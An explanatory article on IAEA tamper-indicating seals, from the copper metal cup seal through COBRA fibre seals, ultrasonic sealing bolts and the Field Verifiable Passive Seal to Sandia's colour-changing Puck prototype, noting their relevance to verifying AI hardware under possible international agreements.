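# IAEA Seals, from Metal Cup Seals to Electronic Optical Seals, and Their Use on AI Hardware

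## What does a seal prove?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep their civil nuclear material out of weapons. These checks are called safeguards. IAEA inspectors visit reactors, fuel plants and stores, count and measure the material there, and compare their findings with the country's accounts. *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), the IAEA's handbook of its instruments, reports about 1,980 inspections of 518 facilities in 2009, or fewer than four per facility on average. The IAEA relies on seals and cameras for the rest of the year, when inspectors are away and the material is held by the people whose declarations they check.

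A seal is a small device that closes a container, door or cabinet and shows whether anyone has opened it since. Seals interest writers on possible international agreements to limit AI because inspectors of AI hardware, like nuclear inspectors, would be away between visits, while the chips stayed in data centers that the inspected party owns and runs. A simple seal also collects no information about what is behind it, which matters to an owner with commercial or military secrets.

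### Seals, locks and tags

A seal need not prevent access, as long as it leaves a permanent and unambiguous record that access occurred, according to *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. Buyers judge a lock by how long it holds against someone with tools, but anyone with pliers can get through the wire of an ordinary seal in a second. The IAEA handbook likewise warns that the agency's seals provide no physical protection of any kind, so guards, fences and locks are still needed to keep thieves out.

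The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a seal as a tamper-indicating device that joins the movable parts of a containment, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the containment. An intruder can still do either, but under this definition both leave damage. The seal's value depends on whether the intruder can hide that damage and whether an inspector can find it.

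Someone can hide tampering by cutting off the seal and replacing it with a copy. Each seal therefore needs a unique identifying feature. NTI calls this feature a tag, and the simplest tags are serial numbers and bar codes. Serial numbers are easy to copy, so seal designers prefer random marks that even the manufacturer would struggle to reproduce.

Every examination of a seal involves two checks. The identity check tests whether the seal is the original, and the integrity check tests whether anyone has opened, cut or repaired the seal or its wire. Both are needed because an undamaged copy can pass the integrity check, and the original seal with a spliced wire can pass the identity check. To defeat a seal is to open, bypass or replace it without leaving evidence that the normal check would find. Before the IAEA authorises a seal for use, experts carry out a vulnerability assessment, a formal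 search for ways to defeat it.

### The three parts of a sealing system

The IAEA glossary divides a sealing system into the containment around the material, the means of applying the seal, and the seal itself. It requires inspectors to examine all three.

Containment means the walls, lid, door or casing that the seal closes. It can be as small as a sample vial or as large as a vault. A metal wire or an optical fibre usually attaches the seal, passing through the closure and returning to the seal body, which holds both ends. This is a loop seal, as are most of the seals relevant to this subject. The IAEA also uses adhesive seals for jobs of a day or less, and under water it can replace one of the ordinary bolts in a container lid with a bolt that is itself a seal.

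Seals also differ in whether they need power. A passive seal needs no power while in place, and someone must examine it to learn its condition. An active seal has a battery and a circuit that continuously monitors the loop and logs each opening and closing, with cryptography to protect the log. The IAEA's current passive seals are single-use, and its active seals are reusable.

Inspectors must remove some passive seals and send them to headquarters in Vienna to be checked. Other passive seals allow in-situ verification, in which the inspector uses a portable reader to check the seal's identity and integrity while it is still attached. Active seals also allow this, and some can send their data to Vienna without an inspector visiting.

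### One cask, from sealing to re-inspection

*Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, an American laboratory that develops seals, illustrates the inspector's problem with a classroom exercise. The class agrees on an item and puts it in a box, which the instructor takes away for the night. The students have to work out how they could be sure the next morning that nobody had removed, replaced or altered the item. This is hard because the person they have to guard against is alone with the box all night.

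Suppose the box is a thick-walled steel cask and the item is spent fuel from a power reactor. The fuel starts in a storage pool, where its radiation makes the water glow blue. The inspector looks down through a viewing device that lets her distinguish irradiated fuel from objects that are not fuel. She watches the operator's crew load the fuel into the cask and bolt down the lid. She then examines the outside of the cask, threads a loop through fittings on the lid and the body, and closes both ends inside the seal. She records the seal's number and an image of its unique markings, and the crew moves the cask to a dry store.

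Three months later the inspector returns and checks the cask for cuts, plugs and fresh welds. She examines the whole loop for breaks or splices and checks that it still runs through both lid and body, because otherwise someone could open the lid without disturbing the seal. Then she compares the seal's markings with the reference image and looks for signs that someone has opened the seal. If only headquarters can verify this type, she cuts the seal off, fits a new one and takes the old one to Vienna, so the result comes after she has left the site.

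If all of this turns out well, she can conclude only that nobody opened the lid between her two visits. That finding and what she saw at the pool together support her main conclusion, that the same fuel is still in the cask.

### What an intact seal leaves open

The seal adds nothing to what the inspector knew on the first day. Reactor fuel comes in assemblies, which are bundles of many thin pins, and the IAEA has a scanner that can detect the removal of a single pin. If the inspector at the pool confirmed that each assembly was irradiated fuel but never checked for missing pins, then three months of intact sealing cannot show whether any were missing when the seal was applied. The IAEA sometimes seals material that no inspector has measured, to "freeze" it until someone can. In that case, an intact seal shows that the quantity has not changed, though no inspector has yet established what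 it is.

A container can have a hole in its side even if the seal on its lid is intact, so the IAEA handbook extends the examination to the container's entire surface, including welded joints. One tool scans part of the surface with a laser and makes a three-dimensional map of its cracks, pits, corrosion and dents. Inspectors compare this map with an earlier one to check whether anyone has cut the container and welded it up again.

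Inspecting the underside of a cask would mean lifting a heavy object full of spent fuel. The IAEA instead runs a seal between the cask and something immovable, because nobody can have reached the underside if the cask has not moved.

Sandia National Laboratories told its trainees that "containment is as important as the seal that closes it." A good seal gives a false sense of precision if nobody can properly inspect the container. Sandia added that containment still lacked sufficient attention. This is partly because facilities choose their own containers, which are of many types, and the IAEA has to find a way to verify each type.

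A seal also does not stop the owner from using what is sealed. This matters little for spent fuel in a cask, which is of no use until it comes out, but it matters a great deal for a reactor, which can run at full power with the seal on its core intact. Richter's *Containment and Surveillance* includes the reactor core among the things that inspectors can watch with seals and cameras, but the IAEA needs other instruments to learn how the operator uses the reactor. It can place a neutron monitor outside the reactor's shielding to follow the power level, or calculate the power from the temperature and flow of the coolant. The coolant measurement can reveal whether the operator has irradiated extra material to produce undeclared plutonium. A rack of AI chips is more like the reactor than the cask, because it can keep computing behind a sealed door.

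A passive seal can show that someone opened it, but not when, and the inspector finds out only at the next check. The IAEA glossary estimates that a country would need one to three months to turn the plutonium in irradiated fuel into metal weapon components. If inspectors visit every three months, someone who took the fuel the day after a visit could finish the components before the next one. However good the seal is, inspectors have to check it often enough for the material it protects. An active seal shortens the delay in discovering that it was opened, provided that someone reads its log in time.

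A broken seal does not prove theft. People break seals by accident, or to get through a door in an emergency. The IAEA treats the break as an anomaly, expects to hear of it by the fastest means available, and resolves it by verifying the material itself.

### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors use seals to maintain what they call continuity of knowledge, which is justified confidence that what they verified earlier has not changed since. A measurement shows an item's state only at the time it is made. If the item is then sealed, inspectors can keep relying on the result for as long as nobody could have touched the item.

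The alternative to relying on a seal is to measure again, which can be slow and expensive. The inspector has to count the items, and weigh them or measure their radiation with instruments accurate to within a few per cent. If she needs an error below 1%, she must take samples for laboratory analysis. Checking an intact seal replaces much of this work, and the IAEA handbook lists the saving in inspection effort among the reasons for sealing.

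Richter points out that much nuclear material is now in heavily shielded pipework, or in thick-walled casks that nobody intends to open for a periodic stocktaking. If the seal on such a cask fails, the inspector cannot simply open it and measure the contents again. Where verification is difficult, the IAEA therefore normally applies two measures, such as two different types of seal or a seal and a camera, chosen so that no single trick or fault can disable both.

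Continuity can also fail before the seal goes on. If the inspector had checked the fuel in the afternoon and sealed the cask the next morning, with nobody watching overnight, the seal would protect whatever was in the cask that morning, even if someone had removed fuel before then. So she or a camera has to watch the fuel from the pool until the cask is closed.

### What the agreements allow

Legally, seals supplement material accountancy. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, requires member countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model for these agreements, defines the aim of safeguards as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The IAEA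 currently defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg. The model text describes material accountancy as "a safeguards measure of fundamental importance" and containment and surveillance, which include seals, as "important complementary measures". It also requires a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy, and seals cannot provide that figure.

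Richter traced this ranking through the agreement that covers European Union members without nuclear weapons. Under that agreement, containment helps define the accounting areas, and the degree of containment influences how many routine inspections a plant receives and how intensive they are. The IAEA may apply its seals only where the parties have agreed to this and specified it in detailed annexes called Subsidiary Arrangements.

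Richter thinks that the ranking reflects an earlier time, when inspectors could still reach and measure most of the material. Where they cannot measure it, they also cannot calculate the probability of detecting a diversion, and they have to rely more on seals and cameras. Two IAEA officials, von Baeckmann and Powers, were more wary. *IAEA Concerns About Advanced Containment and Surveillance Concepts* reports a concern within the agency that proposals to extend the use of such measures frequently rest on unrealistic assumptions and may lead to wrong expectations. Both views can be right, because inspectors rely more on the seal when nobody can open a cask and they have little other evidence, even though the seal itself is no better as evidence.

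### What the IAEA seals

The IAEA seals nuclear material: casks and shipping containers of spent fuel, stored fresh fuel, containers of the uranium gas that enrichment plants process, and whole storerooms. It also seals the vials that carry samples to its laboratories.

The IAEA also seals its own property. Inspectors leave cameras, radiation detectors, equipment cabinets, working papers and supplies at the facility, where the operator's staff could get at them. Footage of an undisturbed storeroom cannot be trusted if someone could have opened the camera. In the camera system the agency began introducing in 2012, a sealed, tamper-indicating core holds the sensitive parts and data, so outside technicians can replace other components without putting the recordings in doubt.

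Cables need protection as well. If a detector does not attach cryptographic proof of origin to its data, someone could feed a false signal into the cable between the detector and the recorder. In 2013, Sandia National Laboratories wrote that the IAEA protected these cables with metal conduit, which inspectors examined by eye, and that the agency needed a better method.

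## How does the metal cup seal work?

The metal cup seal is usually the type that an inspector has to cut off and carry to Vienna. It is a loop seal made of copper and brass, no larger than a coin. It contains no electronics, and an inspector can close it only once. For decades the IAEA used it more than any other type.

### From tax seal to Type E

The IAEA adapted this seal from an existing one. When its inspections began in the early 1960s, at small research reactors, the agency had little equipment and tried several commercial seals. By the autumn of 1966, according to Richter, it was using the seal of the US Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority. The US Brookhaven National Laboratory later developed ways of using solder, a metal alloy that melts easily, to make the seal harder to tamper with. The name "Type E" dates from when the IAEA adopted the seal for routine work.

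In the following decade, inspectors began putting small pieces of radiation-sensitive glass inside the seal, where they fitted easily. The IAEA used this glass at several sites, including reactors that refuel while running, to detect irradiated fuel moving along an unauthorised route. The glass could record that fuel had passed nearby even if nobody had opened the seal.

Published accounts give the seal very different ages. In 2011 the IAEA handbook said it had been in service for more than 30 years, and in 2020 the IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future*, a public call for a better seal, said over forty. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) said over 50 years "in various forms". Counted from 1966, the seal's age was 45, 54 and 55 years at those dates. The two lower figures are still true because they are minimums. They may count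 from the start of routine use of the modified seal and leave out the early trials of the tax seal.

The IAEA's equipment code for this seal is CAPS, and the agency also calls it the metal cap seal or E-CAP. American laboratories tend to write "metal cup seal" or "E-Cup". All of these names refer to the same small case, made of a base and a cap.

### From marking to comparison

Before a seal goes into the field, staff give it a number and scratch a random pattern by hand into the inside surfaces of the cap and base, where nobody can see it once the seal is closed. Smears of solder add to the pattern. Staff record an image of the marks under the seal's number to compare against in the later identity check.

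At the facility, the inspector threads a multistrand metal wire through the closure, brings both ends into the base and snaps a double copper cap onto the base. The case then encloses the wire ends and the marks. The seal has nothing to program or switch on, so attaching it is quick. The handbook mentions quick attachment and removal as a way to limit the inspector's exposure to radiation.

At the next visit, the inspector examines the container and the wire, then cuts the wire and usually fits a new seal with its own number and reference image. The old seal and its wire go to headquarters, where staff open the case and photograph the inside. They compare the scratches and solder smears by eye with those in the old seal's reference image. If the patterns match, the seal is the original.

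A cut wire or a crushed case would be obvious at the facility, but the seal's identity can only be checked in Vienna. Until then, the inspector could unknowingly be carrying a well-made copy among the genuine seals.

### Why the marks are random and hidden

An intruder who cuts the wire and empties the container may try to fit a replacement seal before the next inspection. He can make a copper case and stamp the right number on it, but he also has to reproduce the marks inside the original seal, which he cannot see without opening it.

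The marks are hidden inside the seal, so an attacker cannot study them before deciding whether the theft is worth the risk. Once he has cut the wire, he can break the original open, photograph the inside and spend weeks on a copy. But by the time he learns how difficult the marks are to copy, he has destroyed the only seal that would pass the check. He then has to match scratches of a particular depth and curve, and solder that hardened in an accidental shape.

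Both halves carry marks, so a forger also gains little by keeping one genuine half and replacing the other. But the marks don't protect against someone who can remove the original cap and put it back without visible damage, because the original marks would still be there. The IAEA depends on the case itself to show damage from such an attempt. It also depends on the reference images, since anyone who could replace an image in the archive could make a copy pass. Finally, it depends on the people who compare the seals with those images. In 2011 they had about 20,000 of these seals to verify each year, and the handbook described the work as very labour intensive.

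### Why the wire needs its own check

The marks inside the case cannot show whether the wire has been spliced, so inspectors have to examine its whole length. They have traditionally done this by looking at the wire and running it through their fingers. *Seal Wire Integrity Verification Instrument* (Good, Skorpik and colleagues, 2009), a study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, criticizes both methods as subjective. One inspector may feel a bump where another feels nothing, and neither method produces a measurement that others can review. The laboratory wanted an instrument that was easy to use in the field, had a low error rate and kept a record that others could audit.

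Cutting the wire makes the examination easier, because the inspector can then pull it out and inspect its whole length. While the wire is in place, part of it may run behind a flange or through a fitting, which restricts access. Sun, Enders and Meyer point to this problem in *Ultrasonic inspection of seal wires for nuclear security applications*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The problem affects any plan to check a wire seal without removing it, however good the identity check on the seal body is.

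### What the delay costs

The delay in detecting an opened seal includes both the time between inspections and the time needed to send the seal to Vienna and examine it. Suppose someone replaces a seal with a copy the day after an inspection, the next inspection is three months later, and the journey and examination take three more weeks (an illustrative figure). The IAEA would then learn of the opening almost four months after it happened. To keep the total within three months, it would have to inspect more often.

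The delay also reduces the assurance the new seal provides. The inspector attaches it on the assumption that the old one will pass. If the old one fails, continuity of knowledge was lost at some unknown time before her visit, and the new seal has spent three weeks on contents that may have been changed before she attached it. She then has to return and verify the material again. If she had known the result on site, she could have questioned the operator and started measuring that day.

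A smaller drawback is that each check uses up a seal, even when nothing is wrong. Another is that the removed seal is evidence, so the inspector has to protect it from being swapped or damaged on the way to headquarters. Enders and colleagues, who worked at the IAEA, wanted a seal that inspectors could verify in the field, partly because it would give more timely results.

### What became of the 2011 modernization

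The 2011 handbook announced a two-part programme to detect damage to the metal cup seal's wire and to make the seal harder to counterfeit.

The first was laser surface authentication. A laser sweeps across a small area of metal, and sensors record how the microscopic roughness of the surface scatters the light. A computer can then compare the signal with an earlier scan of the same spot. The IAEA expected this to be more automated and less prone to error than comparing images. The laser can also scan the top of a closed seal, so an inspector could check the seal's identity without cutting it off. Inspectors could do this everywhere only once every seal in the field had a laser scan on file. A matching scan would still not show whether someone had lifted the original cap and put it back.

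The second part was an eddy-current probe for the wire. An alternating current in a coil produces small circulating currents, called eddy currents, in nearby metal. A break, a joint or a patch of solder disturbs these currents and changes the coil's electrical response, so a repair that looks and feels smooth can still appear in the reading. Good and colleagues had built a bench-top system, then delivered two laboratory prototypes, which IAEA staff tried out. The United States paid for the work through its programme of technical assistance to IAEA safeguards. According to the handbook, inspectors were expected to have the probe in 2012.

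Neither part seems to have changed how inspectors handled the seal. In 2013 Sandia's training slides still described laser authentication as a possibility and the wire instrument as under investigation. They also mentioned that the IAEA was looking to replace the seal and that there was research on ceramic and glass bodies. *Current Research on Containment Technologies for Verification Activities* (Smartt, Krementz and Kuhn, 2014) stated that inspectors could not verify the integrity of the metal cup seal in place.

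By 2020, laser scanning had evidently not become a routine way to check seals on site. The best evidence is the IAEA's call for ideas that year, which described inspectors still bringing seals back to Vienna and asked for a way to confirm a seal's authenticity in the field without breaking it. Nine years earlier, laser scanning had been expected to make such checks possible. Headquarters may have used laser scans for its own comparisons, where they would have saved labour.

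It is less clear whether the IAEA uses the wire probe. Smartt and colleagues mentioned in 2014 that instruments for testing seal wires were available. But Sun and colleagues describe wire checks as still relying mainly on visual inspection, and studied ultrasound as an alternative. Their remark covers nuclear security in general, so it does not rule out some use of the probe by the IAEA.

Some of the work continued after the programme ended. Sandia and Savannah River National Laboratory designed a ceramic seal with a fluorescent coating that reveals tampering under ultraviolet light. They made the coating transparent so that a laser could still read the surface beneath it and identify the seal.

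### Adhesive seals for a single day

For short jobs the IAEA uses a much simpler adhesive seal (equipment code VOID). It is commercial sealing tape made of a special material that shows evidence of being peeled off and visibly deforms if someone sticks it down again. It needs no wire or fittings for one, so an inspector can put it across the edge of a door or box.

The IAEA limits adhesive seals to about 24 hours. Solvents or extreme temperatures can weaken the glue, and an intruder with months to experiment has a better chance of lifting the tape cleanly than one with a single night. Sandia's slides mention research into inks that change colour permanently when someone attacks the tape in these ways. Tape also has to stick to a surface that may be dusty or damp, while the metal cup seal hangs on its wire and doesn't have to stick to anything.

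Within that limit, the tape is useful, for example when an inspector finishes measuring in the evening and cannot fit a lasting seal until the next morning. It is cheap and takes almost no effort to maintain or supply. The metal cup seal takes more work, mostly after its removal, but it can stay in place for years.

### Weather and handling

A seal has to withstand its environment as well as tampering. If it corrodes in a damp storeroom or snaps in the cold, inspectors have to investigate a break that no intruder caused.

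At Sandia, Horton and Waddoups (1993) surveyed the seals in use at US Department of Energy sites and looked for similar types on the market. They then set requirements and tested the available seals for durability in handling and resistance to tampering, as described in *Tamper-Indicating Devices and Safeguards Seals Evaluation Test Report*. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory later ran environmental tests on tamper-indicating devices (TIDs) for a Russian store for material from dismantled nuclear weapons. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored the work, which Tanner, Undem and colleagues (2002) reported in *TID Environmental Performance Testing In Support of the Mayak Fissile Material Storage*.

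Sandia's slides describe the metal cup seal as physically robust and able to survive extreme conditions, and Smartt and colleagues also call it environmentally robust. It helps that the seal has no battery to run down and no electronics for radiation to damage. But a seal that withstands frost and rough handling can still be easy for a skilled person to open, so Horton and Waddoups had good reason to separate their two groups of tests.

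### Why it lasted, and why the IAEA wanted a successor

The seal stayed in service because it was cheap and simple. It is cheap enough to throw away after one use, small and light enough for an inspector to carry many at once, and can stay on a container for years without attention. Any replacement had to compete with these advantages, and a more capable seal would have been little use to the IAEA if it cost too much to attach thousands of them.

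But the seal's low purchase price doesn't include most of the work of using it. For each seal, someone has to prepare and record the marks, bring the seal back, open it and compare the images. Smartt and colleagues called this "operationally burdensome". They also argued that sealing equipment has to develop because the tools of potential adversaries do, and adversaries have had a long time to study a design from the 1960s.

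In its 2020 call for proposals, the IAEA asked for authentication in the field, materials that would make tampering more obvious, and any new technology that could improve the existing seal. Applicants had until 27 July 2020 to submit written proposals, and the agency could then ask for prototypes. In 2022 it announced that it had completed the Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS), its designated replacement for the metal cup seal.

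## How can a passive seal be checked on the spot?

Like the metal cup seal, seals made for in-situ verification carry a random mark, but theirs is placed where a portable reader can reach it without anyone opening the seal. The IAEA was using several such seals years before it began to replace the metal cup seal.

### A random feature, recorded and compared

At installation, the inspector records a random physical feature of the seal that nobody knows how to reproduce. At the next visit, she records it again and compares the two readings. If they match, the seal passes the identity check. For the integrity check, the seal also needs a part that breaks, shifts or changes colour when someone opens the seal. In some designs, one reading covers both checks.

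Designs get their random feature at different stages. Staff scratch the metal cup seal before it goes into the field. The plastic containers in which inspectors ship sample vials get a random swirl pattern in the mould, and the IAEA receives the reference images when it buys the containers. Cylinders of uranium gas need no added mark, because a laser reader can recognise each one by the fine irregularities of its surface.

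Anyone who handles a seal before the inspector does can copy any pattern it already has. If the pattern forms only when the inspector closes the seal, a forger has nothing to copy until the seal is in place.

If a reader can reach the pattern, so can the operator's staff, who are alone with the seal for months and can photograph it without leaving damage. The metal cup seal prevents this by hiding its marks, but a seal that inspectors check in place needs a pattern that is too hard to reproduce even for someone who knows exactly what it looks like.

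The comparison also needs some tolerance. Two readings of a genuine seal are never identical, because dust, lighting and the position of the reader change between visits. If the tolerance is too wide, a good copy passes, but if it is too narrow, genuine seals fail and inspectors must verify the material again each time.

### COBRA

The COBRA seal (equipment code FBOS) is a loop seal with a bundle of plastic optical fibres in place of the metal wire. The inspector threads the bundle through the closure and brings both ends into the seal body. Closing the body fixes the fibre ends in a random arrangement, which identifies the seal from then on.

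To read the seal, the inspector shines a light into the ends of the loop and looks at them under magnification. Light that enters a strand at one end leaves it at the other, so the ends appear as a pattern of bright points. The IAEA handbook describes the COBRA V version, whose verifier consists of a still video camera, a small screen and a head that holds the seal body. Immediately after attaching the seal, the inspector puts it into the head and records a reference image. On a later visit she records a second image, which she can print and compare with the first.

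The picture checks the seal's integrity as well as its identity. Someone who cut the bundle to open the lid would have to rejoin each strand to its original other half to reproduce the picture. A mismatched strand sends its light to a different place in the picture, and an unconnected strand goes dark. Opening the seal body would also free the fibre ends, which are unlikely to settle in the same arrangement when the body is closed again.

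Checking an optical seal also tests the whole length of its loop, including any part behind a flange. Inspectors cannot examine that part of a metal wire while it is in place. However, researchers have found a weakness in some optical seals and proposed a quantum seal to address it.

COBRA V has a further identity feature in its body, which is made of polycarbonate, a tough transparent plastic. During moulding, the manufacturer mixes in small reflective metal particles, which set in random positions as the plastic hardens and form a reflective particle tag. To copy the tag, a counterfeiter would have to reproduce each particle's position and tilt inside solid plastic, because a particle with a different tilt reflects light in a different direction.

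A single picture shows both the particles, which identify the seal's body, and the fibre ends, which identify the closed loop. A seal with the original loop in a new body would therefore fail the comparison, even if the fibre pattern were unchanged.

An inspector can check a COBRA seal on the spot, without sending it to Vienna and waiting weeks for the result. The check still relies partly on human judgement, because in the 2011 procedure a person compared two pictures by eye. The inspector must also be able to reach the seal and hold the verifier to it, which exposes her to radiation if the seal is next to spent fuel.

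### Bolts that inspectors read with sound

Spent fuel in a storage pool is several metres under water, where nobody can thread a loop by hand, so the IAEA uses its sealing bolts there.

Each bolt contains a random arrangement of metal discs. The inspector places an ultrasonic transducer, which sends and receives sound pulses too high to hear, against the bolt. Each disc reflects part of the pulse, and echoes from deeper discs return later, so the sequence of echoes serves as the bolt's signature. The method suits a pool because water carries ultrasound far better than air does. An automated reader compares the signature with the one stored at installation, and its software guides the inspector through the steps and manages the database of seals.

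A thin pin in the bolt shows whether the seal is intact. The pin is frangible (it breaks rather than bends), and it breaks when someone tries to remove the bolt. The reader then still detects the discs but not the pin.

An inspector who finds a broken seal can therefore tell on the spot whether it is the original. An original may have broken by accident, for example when a crane hit it, but a bolt with the wrong signature is a substitute, which is much harder to explain innocently.

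The IAEA lists two versions. The JRC CANDU Sealing System (JCSS), named after the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, secures stacks of fuel from CANDU reactors, a Canadian design whose fuel comes in short bundles. The Ultrasonic Sealing Bolt (USSB) closes the lids of shipping and storage containers for fuel from light water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. Both are unaffected by radiation, remain reliable in very harsh conditions and can last for decades. However, they must replace a bolt on the container, whereas a loop can pass through almost any fitting.

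### A bolt with a fibre loop

Operators move older spent fuel from pools into dry casks, where it may stay for decades. Replacing and checking the seals on a growing number of casks takes inspectors' time and exposes them to radiation. Littmann, Sironi and colleagues (2015) presented the Ultrasonic Optical Sealing Bolt (UOSB) for these casks. It keeps the discs and breakable pin of the JCSS and adds a fibre-optic cable, so it is in principle two seals in one.

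The designers wanted redundancy, so that if the ultrasonic part stopped working after twenty years, the fibre loop could still show that the cask had stayed closed. Nobody would then have to open a cask of spent fuel to restore continuity of knowledge. The two parts also work on different physical principles, so a method of defeating the ultrasonic check would not work on the fibre. However, they share one bolt, which makes them less independent than two seals at separate points on the lid.

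The bolt went through several design changes, field trials and a vulnerability assessment. Littmann and colleagues call the assessment positive, but their summary does not give details. The first bolts went onto dry casks at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania in June 2014, together with COBRA seals and EOSS, the IAEA's electronic seal. A fibre loop can thus serve either a passive or an active seal. The IAEA gave the system its "Category A" equipment label in October 2014.

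### The Field Verifiable Passive Seal

COBRA and the ultrasonic bolts did not replace the metal cup seal as the IAEA's general-purpose seal. The agency's own designers then worked on a successor to the cup seal. In 2021, Enders and colleagues described the designers' task as balancing cost, security and usability. The new seal also had to be acceptable for joint use, in which the IAEA shares equipment with another inspectorate or a national authority, and it had to replace one that was "ingrained into the culture of Safeguards".

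The IAEA demonstrated the result, the FVPS, on the sidelines of its 2022 General Conference. Like its predecessor, the seal is no larger than a coin. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, and an inspector can close it without tools. It has no battery or electronics and needs no maintenance while attached.

Each component has a unique structure and pattern etched into its surface. The IAEA's experts explained that these patterns prevent anyone from copying or replacing a component without detection. They said the seal also has other tamper-indicating features, which they did not describe in public.

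When the inspector attaches the seal, she uses a handheld reader to enter its location and take reference photographs. On a later visit, she uses the reader to check the seal against those photographs. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the reader has customised software and an attachment with a lens and a light.

The reader also records who attached or checked the seal, where, and when. Inspectors used to manage this information by hand. The record matters because a genuine, undamaged seal is poor evidence if the files place it on the wrong cask or if nobody can establish who attached it.

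Nicolette Seyffert, an information security officer on the project, said that the reader makes tampering immediately obvious and that the seal no longer needs to go back to Vienna. If this holds in practice, inspectors won't have to wait for results after each visit, though tampering could still go undetected until the next visit.

These claims come from the agency that designed the seal. The agency's public account gives no figures for how often the reader rejects genuine seals or accepts doctored ones. It covers the seal body but gives no method for testing the wire, so inspectors presumably still examine the wire by eye and by hand. The reader's software and stored photographs need the same protection as the metal cup seal's reference images.

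Verifying a seal in place lets inspectors use the same seal for several visits, but not indefinitely. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) recommends replacing individual seals periodically, because the longer a seal stays in place, the more time an adversary has to plan an attack and to exploit a successful one.

### How far the replacement has gone

As of 2022, the IAEA had made only a few of the new seals, for early use. It planned to expand their use from 2023 and eventually replace all the copper and brass seals. This is a large task, since the IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021.

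The IAEA was still replacing the metal cup seal in 2025. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), an annual report covering the year to the end of June, states that the FVPS "continues to gradually replace" the older seal. It says the new seal reduces the need to return seals to headquarters, so some were still being sent back.

The 2025 statement doesn't specify how many seals had been replaced, when the replacement would end, or whether inspectors were still attaching new metal cup seals or only removing old ones. A metal cup seal can stay in place for years, so some would have remained in the field in 2025 even if the IAEA had stopped issuing them in 2023. A gradual replacement suggests that the IAEA was using both types for at least part of that period.

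Even with the FVPS, the IAEA is still looking for better designs. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026) asked member states and other partners to help develop, deploy and maintain new containment technologies "with improved security and efficiency". The agency did not list this among the 17 capabilities for which it most needed outside support.

### What the IAEA asked for in 2020

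Alongside its call for ideas in 2020, the IAEA published about 40 draft requirements for a passive loop seal. Inspectors had to be able to check the seal in place and attach it with few or no external tools. The seal also needed a unique identity and a body that would reveal tampering.

The seal body also had to hold the captured wire against a constant pull of at least 30 kg, according to *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023). White and colleagues add that the body had to survive a fall from 1.2 m and the weight of a person stepping on it. It also had to withstand temperatures from −50 to +150 °C for up to three years, a requirement they call "somewhat far-reaching".

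Sandia designed its own seal, the Puck, around this list of requirements while the IAEA was developing the FVPS. Sandia's engineers treated the requirements as guidelines and did not try to meet them all. They published their failures in detail, so their work shows better than the IAEA's announcements how hard the requirements are to meet.

### A seal that turns black

The Puck is a transparent disc 30 mm across and 15 mm high, full of small coloured pieces. If air gets in, the pieces turn black and stay black, so an inspector can see the change without an instrument.

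The colour change comes from L-DOPA, a colourless chemical that reacts with oxygen in an alkaline solution to form a dark brown substance similar to melanin, the pigment in skin and hair. The engineers soaked coloured water beads in an alkaline L-DOPA solution. The beads are made of the same absorbent material used in nappies.

Whole beads were too large, so the engineers chopped them in a commercial blender and mixed the pieces with silicone. The silicone separates the pieces, which makes their pattern easier to see, and lets oxygen reach all of them. It sets after about 24 hours and fixes the pieces in place. Every Puck has its own arrangement of colours, which identifies it. *Puck Loop Seal (Final Project Technical Report)* also counts the bubbles that form during processing as identifiers.

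The Puck's shell is 3D-printed acrylic plastic, which lets very little oxygen through. Staff assemble the seal in an airless glovebox and glue on the lid, which makes it a single airtight piece. Unlike the metal cup seal, it has no cap that someone could lift off and put back, and drilling or cutting into it lets in air, which turns it black.

The inspector pushes the wire through the body twice to make the loop. Small teeth inside the body let the wire slide in only one direction, as in a cable tie, so she needs no tool to fasten it. The engineers first planned to hold the wire with glue, but decided that glue would not meet the 30 kg requirement. A hollow plastic cone sits beneath the teeth. If someone pulls hard enough to drag the wire out, the cone collapses and lets in air.

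The hardest part to design is the point where the wire enters. The shell has to keep out oxygen for years, yet an inspector must be able to push a braided steel wire through it in a few seconds. Sandia used soft, rubber-like plugs that close around the wire. In an early trial, a wire that ended inside the seal may have drawn air into the mixture like a straw.

### What happened to the prototypes

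White and colleagues assembled 83 Pucks for testing. One turned black after leaving the glovebox although nobody had tampered with it, a false positive. Four more changed colour after someone inserted the wire. Five of the 83, or 6%, had failed before any test began. Removing the wire turned the seals black, as intended.

An inspector who sees a seal fail during installation can easily replace it. But the engineers noticed most false positives within two hours, not immediately. An inspector who had moved on to the next building could leave behind a seal that turned black that afternoon, and at the next visit nobody could tell this failure from an intrusion.

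The Pucks showed no damage after falls from up to 3 m or under a load of 350 pounds (about 160 kg). Heat was a greater problem. The team kept seals at five temperatures between −30 and +70 °C for up to four days, a far milder test than the IAEA requires. Those at 40 °C and below looked unchanged, but those at 55 and 70 °C darkened. The darkened seals still turned fully black within an hour or two when the engineers drilled a hole of about 1.6 mm into them. Ultraviolet light had a similar ageing effect.

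In a radiation test, eight Pucks spent 12 days near a neutron source. Seals 15 to 20 cm away looked like an unexposed seal and turned black within half an hour of being drilled. Seals that touched the source were already so black that drilling made no visible difference, so they could no longer reveal an intrusion.

The most serious problem was that the Pucks darkened by themselves in ordinary storage at room temperature, and after three to four months some looked as if someone had tampered with them. To find the cause, the team built 85 more, five each of 17 variants. They changed the silicone, layered the contents differently and coated some plugs with clear nail polish. Every seal with plugs aged significantly, and only those without plugs still looked fresh after more than four months.

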